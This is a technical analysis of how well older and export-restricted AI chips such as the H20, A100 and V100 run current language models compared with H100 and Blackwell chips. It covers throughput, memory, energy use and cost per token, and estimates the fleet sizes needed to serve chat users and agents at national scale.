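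Long texts favor the H20 over the H100 because it has more memory left over for caches. With 32,000 tokens per request, an H100 holding this model has room for six requests and an H20 has room for eleven. The H20 then produces about 80 percent more tokens per second, including the time to read the caches. Spreading the model over eight chips would shrink that lead, since the weights would take up less of each chip's memory.

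Measurements support the low-batch part of the claim. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens a second for a single request on one server with eight H20s (the later 141 GB version). The best figure it cites for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, is 384 tokens a second. The B300 has 1.67 times the bandwidth and about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed in the formats used, but was only 1.42 times as fast. The engineers had tuned their software heavily for the H20, so equal effort on the B300 might widen the gap. Still, the speedup is much closer to the ratio of bandwidths than to the ratio of arithmetic speeds.

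In speculative decoding, a small, fast component guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that this can double the speed of a large model, because it uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the H20 at different batch sizes. With one request per chip, checking four tokens at a time instead of two raised output from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With 32 requests per chip, the same change cut output from 675 to 554, because the H20 had no spare arithmetic capacity left and checking the wrong guesses took more time than the right ones saved.

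For a busy service, the H100 is much faster than the H20. An eight-chip H20 server at Ant Group processed 16,500 tokens a second in prefill, or generated 5,700 in decode. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 and 22,300 for an eight-chip H100 server running DeepSeek's model, which makes the H100 3.2 times as fast in prefill and 3.9 times as fast in decode. The comparison somewhat favors the H100 because its prompts were half as long and the two teams set up their systems differently, but such differences are unlikely to hide a 20 percent lead for the H20.

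### How the design of the model changes the balance

Quantisation stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the bytes a chip must read to a quarter, so decode in small batches can run up to four times as fast. Models usually tolerate some loss of precision when they are running rather than training, and developers can often quantise a model after training it. Arithmetic speeds up only if the chip can calculate in the shorter format. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* notes that neither the H100 nor the H200 supports 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so software has to convert 4-bit weights to a longer format before using them. On an A100 with 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, the break-even batch falls from 153 to 38. A chip serving only a few users can answer them much faster, but its maximum output doesn't change.

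Storing weights in fewer bits also saves memory, which can matter as much as the speed. On H20s, LMSYS stored each expert weight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 4 bits instead of 8. This left 1.7 times as much room for caches on a group of 32 chips. On a group of 16, where the weights had filled most of the memory, it left 4.5 times as much.

In a mixture of experts, the chips read only the experts that the batch uses. A single request uses only those chosen for its token, but a large batch uses nearly all of them because different tokens need different experts. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of technical notes, accounts for this in the roofline rule by dividing the active parameters by arithmetic speed and the total parameters by bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters in total as it activates for each token, so its break-even batch is 18 times as large as a dense model's,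 or about 5,300 requests on H100s and 670 on H20s. A group of chips shares that batch, so on 16 H20s it comes to 42 requests per chip, or 21 if speculative decoding checks two tokens per request.

Ant Group's figures for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, roughly fit this. On 16 H20s, output per chip rose from 278 tokens a second with 8 requests per chip to 675 with 32, but only to 714 with 48. That last figure is less than a fifth of what the H20's 8-bit arithmetic speed would allow if the chips only had to do the calculations for the active parameters. The links between the chips were also nearing their limit, so arithmetic speed cannot fully explain why output levelled off.

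DeepSeek's models also use latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short record per token. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), V3 needs 70 KB of cache per token, while Qwen-2.5 72B needs 327 KB and Llama-3.1 405B needs 516 KB. A smaller cache lets more requests fit in memory and reduces the data read at each step.

Latent attention helps chips with strong arithmetic more than it helps the H20. With ordinary attention, each byte of cache supports only about one operation, so memory bandwidth is always the limit. In V3, 128 heads share one record, so each byte read supports about 240 operations. An H100 can perform 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so bandwidth still narrowly limits it. An A100 can perform 153 and an H20 only 37, so arithmetic limits them instead. Somala expects decode with long texts to remain limited by memory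 even with latent attention, which would favour older chips. By this calculation, of these three chips, only the H100 would remain limited by memory.

### Why agents need more arithmetic

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. At each step, the software sends the model everything so far, including its instructions, its earlier actions and the output of its tools. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (Forys, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this text averages 38,000 tokens on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and can reach 100,000. A typical chatbot session is less than a tenth as long.

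Agents also read far more than they write. For example, in a 50-step task where the model writes 200 tokens and receives 1,800 tokens of tool output at each step, it writes 10,000 tokens in total. If the chips reprocess the whole text at every step, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens, or 250 for each token it writes.

Prefix caching avoids most of this. The operator keeps the KV cache between steps, so only the new tokens need prefill. In the example, that cuts the tokens read to 90,000, which is still nine times the number written. But the operator has to store each agent's cache while its tools run. For the 30-billion-parameter model, a 38,000-token cache is 3.8 GB. Operators can move it to the server's ordinary memory, which is too slow for decode but fast enough to reload a cache. If the cache is lost, redoing prefill for the 38,000 tokens takes at least 2.3 seconds on an H100,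 7 on an A100 and 15 on an H20.

Long texts also add arithmetic for each new token, because the chip must compare that token with every earlier one. According to the formula in *Inference Arithmetic*, Llama 70B needs as much arithmetic for these comparisons as for its weights once about 53,000 tokens precede the new one. Many agents work with texts of that length. LMSYS needed 44 seconds to process a million-token prompt on 32 H20s.

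Decode also gets harder because each step has to read a larger cache, so agents need more memory bandwidth as well as more arithmetic speed. A chip like the H20 can still handle much of the workload if the operator can keep most caches. Otherwise, prefill dominates, and the H20's low arithmetic speed becomes a serious handicap.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

If the same chips handle both prefill and decode, one user's long prompt interrupts other users' answers, because prefill occupies the chips' arithmetic units until it finishes. Many operators therefore run prefill on one group of chips and decode on another. After prefill, the first group sends the KV cache over the network to the second. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) calls this separation standard industry practice.

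The transfer is quick if the cache is small. At 50 GB a second, the speed of a fast network link, sending the cache for a 38,000-token text takes about 0.05 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.4 seconds for Llama-3.1 405B. Sizing the two groups correctly is harder, because the balance between reading and writing changes through the day, and a mismatch leaves one group idle.

Separation does not always raise throughput. In simulations by Forys and colleagues that gave each system the same power budget, it raised throughput by up to 82 percent for agents and 29 percent for an ordinary chatbot. In another set, which used hypothetical chips, separation reduced throughput for all eight models tested when prompts were as long as the answers, but raised it for seven of the eight when prompts were a hundred times as long.

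Once prefill and decode are separated, each can run on a different kind of chip. LMSYS did this with two versions of the H20, using the 96 GB version for prefill, which needs to hold a cache only briefly, and the 141 GB version for decode. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new chip design for each phase. The prefill chip has more arithmetic units and cheaper, slower memory, while the decode chip keeps the H100's fast memory but has less arithmetic capacity. In simulation, the prefill chip was 8 percent faster than an H100 at 52 percent lower hardware cost, and the decode chip reached 97 percent of the H100's decode performance with 28 percent less power. The simulations mainly used an older model without experts or latent attention, both of which change how much arithmetic decode needs.

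The H20 resembles that decode chip, although export rules rather than engineering determined its design. Hadidi's model of newer accelerators shows that such a chip loses little speed in decode from its slower arithmetic. Doubling memory bandwidth cut the time per output token by 39 to 49 percent, while doubling arithmetic speed cut it by at most 1.8 percent.

Nvidia now sells its own specialised hardware. Its Vera Rubin platform can combine Rubin GPUs with Groq 3 LPX accelerators, which keep the weights in very fast memory on the processor. The GPUs handle prefill and the part of decode that reads the KV cache, while the Groq chips handle the feed-forward layers, which contain the experts. By Hadidi's figures, a tray of eight Groq chips reads its memory about 60 times as fast as one Rubin GPU but holds only about 4 GB, compared with the GPU's 288 GB. Storing DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits would take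 more than 150 trays. Splitting decode this way also requires sending data between the two kinds of chip twice in every layer that contains experts. Hadidi found no reliable gain per kilowatt from splitting decode, although ByteDance reports doing so on nearly 10,000 GPUs.

Operators can also divide the phases between chips they already own. Splitwise, a research system that *SPAD* cites, assigned prefill to H100s and decode to A100s to reduce cost and power. An operator with only a few modern chips could reserve them for prefill and run decode on its older ones.

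## How well older chips run current models

The usefulness of an older chip depends on whether it can run the model at all, how fast it does so, how much electricity it uses, and whether it is worth its price. Today's models run on chips as old as the V100, provided the operator has enough of them and the software still supports them. Older chips can answer each user at a reasonable speed, but they serve far fewer users than new ones. At market prices, a buyer usually does better with new chips, though this may not hold for an operator that already owns old chips or cannot buy new ones.

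### Fitting the model into memory

The models in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* include DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, their weights take up 0.8 TB and 1.4 TB. The table shows how many chips it takes to hold the weights, excluding KV cache.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Chips for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chips for Kimi K3 |
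|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 288 | 3 | 5 |
| A100 | 80 | 10 | 18 |
| V100 | 32 | 25 | 44 |

An operator would normally use whole servers of eight chips. DeepSeek's model would need two A100 servers or four V100 servers, and Kimi K3 would need three A100 servers or six V100 servers. Any data centre could manage this, but the chips would have to exchange data over the network between servers, which is slower than the connections within a server.

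These figures assume 4-bit weights. Storing a model at lower precision can make it worse, so an operator can't keep shrinking a model until it fits the available chips. Forys and colleagues cut both the weights and the intermediate results of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 8 bits to 4. Its accuracy fell from 75 to 11 percent on a test of school mathematics and from 21 to 6 percent on a test of using software tools. Operators often reduce the precision of only the weights, which harms the model less. The researchers also tested only one model and did not repeat the runs.

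### Missing formats and fading software

Each recent generation of Nvidia chips has added a shorter number format. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the A100 is fastest in 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 in 8-bit and the B200 in 4-bit. An older chip can run a model published in a format the chip lacks if software converts the numbers first, but it doesn't get the extra speed. The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. The A100 has 32 percent of the H100's prefill speed when both use 16-bit arithmetic, but only 16 percent when the model works well in 8 bits and the H100 can run it that way.

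Chips also need kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation efficiently on a particular type of chip. Engineers write the best kernels for new hardware. Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations* describes how FlashAttention 4, a kernel for the attention step, relies heavily on loading, computing and storing data at the same time, which Blackwell chips support better than earlier ones. Older chips must run earlier versions or slower general-purpose code.

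New chips have software problems too. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) report in *InferenceMAX™* that when they set up a nightly benchmark of AI chips, one version of a popular serving program stalled for up to 30 minutes on their B200s. But suppliers have strong reason to fix faults on chips they are selling, and less reason to keep improving software for chips they stopped selling years ago.

AI-Radar's *MiniMax M3 on-premise* reports a user's test in which eight AMD MI50s, data-centre chips from 2018, ran the Chinese model MiniMax M3 at 19 tokens a second, faster than most people read. But the first token took more than a minute, even with a prompt of under 16,000 tokens. An agent that had to wait that long at every step would be close to useless. AI-Radar attributes the delay to slow links between the chips and a design that current inference software no longer optimises for. The test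 fits the general pattern that old chips handle decode much better than prefill.

Sometimes a current model doesn't work at all on an older chip. *LLMs on Old Hardware* (2026), written by a hobbyist, reports that Qwen 3.5 produced endless nonsense on both an old AMD gaming card and a ten-year-old processor without a GPU. The older Qwen 2.5 and a small version of Google's Gemma 4 ran properly on the same card. The paper attributes the failure to Qwen 3.5 being a mixture of experts and needing a form of attention that the card does not support. That is doubtful, since mixtures of experts run on other old chips, and the identical failure on two unrelated processors looks more like a software fault. A company with its own engineers could probably fix it.

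The V100 performs better. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s V100, An 8-Year Old GPU, Now Sells for $100* reports that it runs gpt-oss-20b, a small mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, at about 130 tokens a second, compared with about 90 on a much newer AMD gaming card. On a small Gemma 4 model, the V100 was 42 percent faster than Nvidia's RTX 3060, a gaming card about three years newer. The V100's high-bandwidth memory helps because it provides more bandwidth than most gaming cards have.

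### When smaller models catch up

An operator with old chips can also wait for a smaller model that does the same job. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that run on a single gaming card are six to twelve months behind the frontier. The estimate covers models with up to 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model that size take up 20 GB. They would fit on a 32 GB V100, leaving 12 GB for caches, but not on the 16 GB version that Nvidia also sold.

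A V100 has a memory bandwidth of 0.9 TB/s, so if it must read 20 GB of weights for each token, it can generate at most 45 tokens a second for one user. An A100 could reach about 100. Real speeds would be lower, but usable. The chip's age may hardly matter for tasks that last year's best models could do, such as summarising documents or sorting messages. The estimate is much less informative about long agentic tasks, where small models tend to trail large ones by more than they do on benchmarks and the cache for a long text could fill the remaining memory.

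### How far behind is one generation?

Somala reasons from memory bandwidth, which by his figures grows only about 1.6-fold every two years. He cites no benchmark for his estimate of 60 to 70 percent or for his claim that older GPUs often give better inference performance per dollar.

That described the step from the A100 to the H100 well, but bandwidth has grown faster since. The next table gives the older chip's rated performance as a share of the newer one's. The Blackwell bandwidth comes from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which put it at 64 TB/s for a server with eight B200s.

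| Older and newer chip | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100 | 61% | 32% |
| H100 and Blackwell | 42% | 40% |

Even when bandwidth is the only limit, an H100 should therefore decode at about 42 percent of a Blackwell chip's speed.

Benchmarks show a larger gap. A chip can generate text quickly for each user or serve many users at once, but not both. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A fair comparison therefore measures the chips' total output at the same speed per user.

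SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell GPUs, on a Chinese model with 230 billion parameters. The prompts are about 8,000 tokens long and the answers about 1,000. The costs are for a large cloud company that owns its chips, at $1.17 an hour for each H100 and $1.86 for each GB200. Dividing the hourly cost by the cost per token gives each chip's output, and the last column compares the two chips' output.

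| Speed for each user (tokens/s) | H100 cost per million tokens | GB200 cost per million tokens | H100 output as a share of GB200 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.19 | $0.060 | 20% |
| 71 | $0.28 | $0.11 | 25% |
| 91 | $0.42 | $0.19 | 28% |

The older chip produces less than half of what Somala's estimate implies, and its tokens cost two to three times as much. Later versions of both generations are somewhat closer in output. SemiAnalysis' comparison on the same model implies that an H200 produces 26 to 43 percent as much as a GB300, and the share is higher at higher speeds per user.

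The gap is wider than the ratings predict for several reasons. Blackwell chips have more memory, so they can hold caches for larger batches. A system of 72 linked chips can also spread a large model's experts across more chips than an eight-chip server can. Blackwell is also faster in low-precision number formats, which helps when the test uses them.

On DeepSeek's models, Blackwell chips produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper chips, depending on the speed each user gets, according to a summary of *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. The upper end probably comes from speeds that Hopper chips can barely reach. A chip near its top speed can serve few users at once, so its cost per token rises sharply. An operator with Hopper chips would offer a slower service instead.

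A newer chip can cost more to use than an older one. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, the GB300 costs 10 to 18 percent more per token than the GB200, an earlier version of the same generation. By the same division as before, the GB200 produces 89 to 95 percent as much as the GB300. Somala's estimate of 60 to 70 percent is therefore too low for a chip that is half a generation old, and it is too high for the step from Hopper to Blackwell.

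Software also affects how fast older chips run current models. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that keeps one continuous job running on the GPU instead of starting thousands of small ones. With it, a server of eight B200s gave a single user 340 tokens a second on the Chinese model GLM-5, almost twice the 181 that the newer GB300 reached with ordinary software. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use TileRT to sell faster versions of their models from GPUs they own. However, it greatly reduces a server's total output, because each server handles only one request at a time. It also supports few models, and engineers have to adapt it to each new design.

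In all these comparisons, the H100 gives each user the same speed as the Blackwell chips but serves fewer users. A person who gets 50 tokens a second cannot tell which chip produced them, so a chip one generation old still provides acceptable service.

### Electricity per token

The ratings also give a rough idea of energy use. The energy for each token depends on a chip's power divided by its memory bandwidth in decode, and by its arithmetic speed in prefill. The next table calculates these ratios from the chips' rated power, which is 1,000 watts for the B200, and shows them relative to the H100, which is set to 1.

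| Chip | Energy per token in decode | Energy per token in prefill (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| A100 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On these figures, the A100 is no worse than the H100 in decode, because its lower power makes up for its lower bandwidth. The advantage of new chips is again larger in measured output than in the ratings. Chen and colleagues found that, running gpt-oss-120b, H100s produced 900,000 tokens a second per megawatt and B200s 2.8 million, about three times as many. At around 180 tokens a second per user, B200s produced seven times as many per megawatt as H100s.

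With DeepSeek-R1, the GB200 rack produced about eight times as many tokens per megawatt as an H200 server. That comparison is less even, because the rack used 4-bit numbers while the H200s used 8-bit ones, and the H200s ran as a single server without some of the techniques that large operators use. All these figures also assume that every component draws its full rated power. Chen and colleagues point out that chips draw less when memory bandwidth is the limit, so the true energy per token is lower.

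The difference in electricity cost is small. At 900,000 tokens a second per megawatt, H100s use 0.31 kWh to process a million tokens, which costs 2.5 cents at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. B200s use 0.10 kWh, which costs 0.8 cents. If the V100 needs 1.6 to 3.4 times as much energy as the H100, its electricity costs between 4 and 9 cents, or more for models that gain from short number formats. An operator could easily pay that for most uses. Obtaining the power is harder than paying for it, and an operator with a fixed supply gets only a third as many tokens from H100s as from B200s.

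### Mixed fleets

Operators rarely have only old chips, so researchers have tried combining old chips with better ones. The best-known early attempt, Splitwise (2023), uses H100s for prefill and A100s for decode. Splitwise measured both phases on both chips and estimated that clusters built this way could deliver 1.4 times the throughput of existing ones at 20 percent lower cost. It also considered clusters that separated the phases using only one type of chip, so the gain does not all come from using older hardware.

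Splitwise used an older chip with as much memory as the newer one. In *Cronus*, Liu, Xu and Hu (2025) tested chips with unequal memory, pairing an 80 GB A100 with either an A10 or an A30, which each have 24 GB. All three chips belong to the same generation, so the experiment compares strong and weak chips more than new and old ones. They ran two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 recorded conversations, with prompts averaging about 1,000 tokens and answers about 250. The next table gives their results for Llama 3 8B.

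| Arrangement | A100 with A10 (requests/s) | A100 with A30 (requests/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill on the A100, decode on the weaker chip | 1.31 | 2.93 |
| Prefill on the weaker chip, decode on the A100 | 4.11 | 6.14 |
| Model layers divided between the chips | 3.86 | 3.96 |
| A separate copy of the model on each chip | 7.28 | 8.54 |
| Cronus | 7.39 | 8.70 |

The arrangement most like Splitwise came last. The model's weights take up 16 GB, which leaves at most 8 GB on the weaker chip, enough for the caches of fewer than 50 average conversations. The A100 has room for nearly 400. When it was paired with the A10, 89 percent of the A100's capacity went unused while it waited for decode to catch up.

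Cronus gives the weaker chip the first part of each prompt and leaves the rest of prefill and all of decode to the A100. It adjusts the division for every request so that both chips stay busy. But the simplest arrangement, with a separate copy of the model on each chip, did almost as well with Llama and slightly better with Qwen. The advantage of Cronus was that its longest waits for a first token were up to 55 percent shorter than with separate copies, because no request depended on the weak chip alone. An operator who can tolerate some slow answers may not need special software to use its weaker chips, as long as each chip can hold the model.

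Old chips may be more useful for decode, with cheap new chips handling prefill. Wei and colleagues built a system that used one A100 for decode and four cards from Tenstorrent, a smaller US chip company, for prefill. The cards cost about $1,300 each because they use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Prefill hardly needs HBM's bandwidth, and the researchers found that about 97 percent of an A100's memory bandwidth went unused while it processed 4,000-token prompts. They compared their system with one that used two A100s, one for each phase.

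The test measured how many requests a second a system could handle while keeping at least 90 percent of them within time limits. The mixed system handled 2.3 times as many as the two A100s with an 8-billion-parameter model, 3.2 times as many with 14 billion and 1.85 times as many with 32 billion. For the same spending on chips, the advantage was 3.0 to 4.8 times. With a 4-billion-parameter model and short prompts, the two A100s handled more, at 45.6 requests a second against 24 for the mixed system, because a single A100 could process those prompts in a few hundredths of a second.

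The time limits were generous. For the largest model, a user might wait seven seconds for the first token and then receive about four tokens a second; Chen and colleagues consider even five far too slow for a chatbot. The prompts were also no longer than about 4,000 tokens, a small fraction of what an agent reads. With prompts of 16,000 tokens or more, the A100 became faster than the four cards. The experiment still shows that a six-year-old chip can do useful decoding alongside new hardware from another company, even though the two store numbers differently.

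Chinese companies have an interest in such combinations. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from the telecoms company ZTE that links GPUs from different suppliers, partly to use idle chips and partly to depend less on one supplier. SambaNova, a US maker of AI chips, proposes the reverse of Splitwise, according to AI Infra Summit (2026). Customers would keep their ageing Nvidia GPUs and add SambaNova's new machines for decode.

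### What a buyer would choose

Forys and colleagues asked in August 2026 which chips an operator would rent on a fixed hourly budget, given eight types of Nvidia GPU in Amazon's cloud, from the M60 and V100 to the A100 and H100. Their simulation split both prefill and decode into attention and feed-forward layers, and each of these four stages could run on a different type of chip. With prompts of 100,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the search assigned H100s to 31 of the 32 stages across eight models, and a group of A100s to the other, a prefill stage of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

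The result follows from how Nvidia designs its GPUs. The H100 has both faster arithmetic and higher bandwidth than the older chips, so none of them is specialized for either. When the researchers let the simulation design chips freely, it produced very different designs for each stage. The design for attention in decode had the highest bandwidth available, 8 TB/s, but only 25 to 250 trillion FLOP/s. A V100 has enough arithmetic speed for that work but only about a ninth of the bandwidth.

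This is fairly strong evidence against renting older chips, especially since the simulation used full-precision models and so left out any benefit from the H100's 8-bit format. However, the conclusion depends on one company's prices, as the researchers acknowledge, and they checked the parts of their simulator against real hardware but not the whole system. The A100 in the comparison was also the 40 GB version, which has less memory and bandwidth than the 80 GB one.

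The results also depend on the workload. The simulation doesn't use prefix caching, so the chips process every long prompt from the beginning. In SemiAnalysis' recordings of coding agents, the median prompt has 140,000 tokens, but ideal caching would leave only about 1,100 of them to process. Prefill would then be a small part of the work, and the A100 would lose its largest disadvantage.

The simulation compares chips from a renter's point of view, but some users face a different choice. A company that bought A100s years ago cannot recover the purchase price by leaving them idle, so it should compare the cost of running them with the full cost of new chips. A state cut off from H100s cannot get them whatever its budget, and may have to choose between old chips and none.

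Chen and colleagues put electricity and data-centre space at less than 20 percent of the total cost of owning AI chips. In the MiniMax figures, 20 percent of the full cost of an H100 producing 50 tokens a second for each user is about $0.04 per million tokens, while new GB200s would cost $0.06, including the purchase price. An owner would therefore keep existing H100s running, even though their tokens cost three times as much as the GB200s' when the purchase price of both chips is included. Repair and staff costs would narrow the H100s' advantage.

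Replacing H100s becomes worthwhile when power or space is scarce and new chips are available, because the new chips could produce three times as many tokens per megawatt. But the replacements may require a new building. Rubin systems need liquid cooling, and AI Infra Summit notes that many existing data centres cannot provide it.

### Prices and working lives

Chip prices suggest that many companies find older hardware worth using. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, charges $2.00 an hour for an H100 in 2026. It argues that an A100 with a lower hourly price can still cost more per token, and it has an interest in saying so, but the chips' rated performance supports the claim. Compared with an H100 at $2.00 an hour, an A100 is cheaper per token for decode only if it rents for less than about $1.22 an hour, and for prefill only below about $0.63. For a small service that cannot keep an H100 busy,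 the lower hourly price may matter more than the cost per token.

Demand for A100s has held up regardless. Brannin McBee, a co-founder of the GPU rental company CoreWeave, sees "incredibly robust demand" for GPUs as far back as the A100's generation and no decline for older models, according to PC Gamer's *CoreWeave co-founder says even older GPUs are still rising in price*. He attributes this largely to inference, since many jobs don't need the latest chip. CoreWeave owns many older GPUs and benefits if investors believe demand for them is strong, but it could not raise prices if customers had better options.

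The A100 went on sale in 2020, so the first ones have now outlasted the four-year working life that SemiAnalysis assumed in its cost calculations. The investor Michael Burry accuses large technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. Ma reports his estimate that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alpine Macro's analysts think such fears are overstated, because demand for inference keeps older chips in use.

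A chip can keep working and earning money for six years or more while losing most of its value relative to newer chips, as the H100 has relative to Blackwell. Current prices reflect a shortage of computing power and would fall if the supply of new chips caught up with demand. The shortage lasts longer in a country that cannot freely import new chips, so old chips stay useful for longer there.

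## How much hardware it takes to deploy at national scale

One copy of a large model can run on a few old servers. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, fits on a single server of eight A100s at 4 bits per parameter. But a state that wants AI in wide use must serve many people or agents at once. The argument's third premise is that enough older chips exist to run such a model at a scale that matters. This is plausible for a basic chat service, even one with hundreds of millions of users. Agents need hundreds or thousands of times as much hardware per user, and older chips supply only a small part of the world's computing power, so the premise is much less plausible for them.

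### Chips for a chat service and for agents

The size of a fleet follows from a short formula:

chips = simultaneous users × tokens per second for each ÷ tokens per second per chip

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides figures for the last term. Epoch modelled Kimi K2.6 on racks of 72 Blackwell chips and adjusted the results to match 111 benchmark runs of the model's previous version. The best match had the chips reaching 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth. Dividing Epoch's totals for all the Blackwell chips in these racks by the number of chips gives each chip's output, for answers of 1,000 tokens:

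- about 5,800 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts;
- about 1,700 with 25,000-token prompts;
- about 145 with 128,000-token prompts.

The longest prompts are 16 times as long as the shortest, but the chip produces a fortieth as much output with them because it must compare every token with all the earlier ones.

Suppose a chat service has 100 million daily users, and each receives ten answers of 1,000 tokens a day. That averages 12 million tokens a second, or 23 million in the busiest hour if traffic is then twice the average. If each answer is generated at 35 tokens a second, 660,000 people are receiving answers at once during that hour. Suppose a state also runs a million coding agents, each writing 35 tokens a second without pause. The agents generate 35 million tokens a second in total.

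The table shows the chips and power each service needs. It assumes that an H100 produces a fifth as much as a Blackwell chip, as in SemiAnalysis' MiniMax comparison at 50 tokens a second, and that an A100 produces 32 percent as much as an H100, which is the ratio of their arithmetic speeds. The power figures are twice the chips' rated power, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips.

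| Service | Blackwell | H100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat for 100 million daily users | 4,000 chips, 10 MW | 20,000 chips, 28 MW | 63,000 chips, 50 MW |
| A million agents, 25,000-token prompts | 20,000 chips, 52 MW | 100,000 chips, 140 MW | 315,000 chips, 250 MW |
| A million agents, 128,000-token prompts | 240,000 chips, 630 MW | 1.2 million chips, 1,700 MW | 3.8 million chips, 3,000 MW |

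Based on its ratings, a Rubin chip should produce 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as a Blackwell chip, so a Rubin fleet would need about half as many chips for the same output.

An agent in this table needs 500 to 6,000 times as much hardware as a chat user. It writes 3 million tokens a day, and some workplaces already approach that per employee. Epoch cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and converts this to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7.

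The agent figures are much less certain than the chat figures. Epoch assumes that the chips process the whole prompt for every request, but Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that more than 95 percent of the text in the coding sessions of SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark can come from the cache. A well-run service should therefore need far fewer chips than the last row suggests, although decode still requires reading a long cache for every token.

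Older chips may also do worse with agents than assumed in the table. NVIDIA reports that a rack of its GB300 chips serves up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200, while the table implies a gap of less than threefold. If NVIDIA's figure applied, the Hopper fleet would need about seven times as much power, but the company has chosen a favourable case.

An army needs little hardware for routine use. If two million soldiers used the chat service as much as civilians do, about 1,300 A100s would be enough. But the formula depends on how many people use the service at once, and soldiers may all need answers at the same time. If a quarter of them asked a question in the same minute, the army would need about 47,000 A100s to answer everyone at 35 tokens a second. It would need fewer if it gave some users priority or made others wait.

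### How developers divide their computing power

OpenAI's fleet is a check on the chat estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts the last figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and development, including training, and the rest to run inference for its roughly one billion users. The research and development share was larger in 2024.

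If the even split also applied to the fleet at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 870 H100-equivalents of inference capacity for every million users, compared with 200 for the chat service in the table. Part of the difference is that, beyond basic chat, OpenAI serves reasoning models, coding agents and business customers, and needs spare capacity for growth. A state that wants to match a leading commercial service should therefore plan for at least four times as many chips as the formula gives for basic chat.

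Final training runs use less of the fleet than the even split might suggest. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other AI labs. A state that runs models trained elsewhere avoids nearly all research and development. With the same hardware as OpenAI, it could devote almost twice as much compute to inference as OpenAI does, as long as it could keep obtaining new models.

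Other labs are not far behind OpenAI in computing capacity. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.6 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. Including OpenAI, the five labs have about 6.1 million, well under half of the world's operating total. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, advertising and cloud customers' workloads.

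### How much of the world's computing power is old

Old chips make up a small share of installed capacity because capacity grows so quickly. If it grows g-fold each year, capacity k years ago was 1/gᵏ of today's. Chips more than k years old therefore supply at most that share now, and less if their owners have retired some. With threefold annual growth, chips more than two years old supply at most a ninth of today's capacity.

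Actual sales give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global capacity at 17.1 million. Growth has since slowed somewhat. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest year's growth in capacity at 2.6-fold.

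The next table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates by age. Its last column assumes that the 20 million H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold in 2026.

| Chips | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of total, end of 2025 | Share of total, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s and A800s sold in 2022–23 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.6% |
| All chips sold before 2024 | 1.6 | 8% | 3% |
| All chips sold before 2025 | 6.9 | 34% | 13% |
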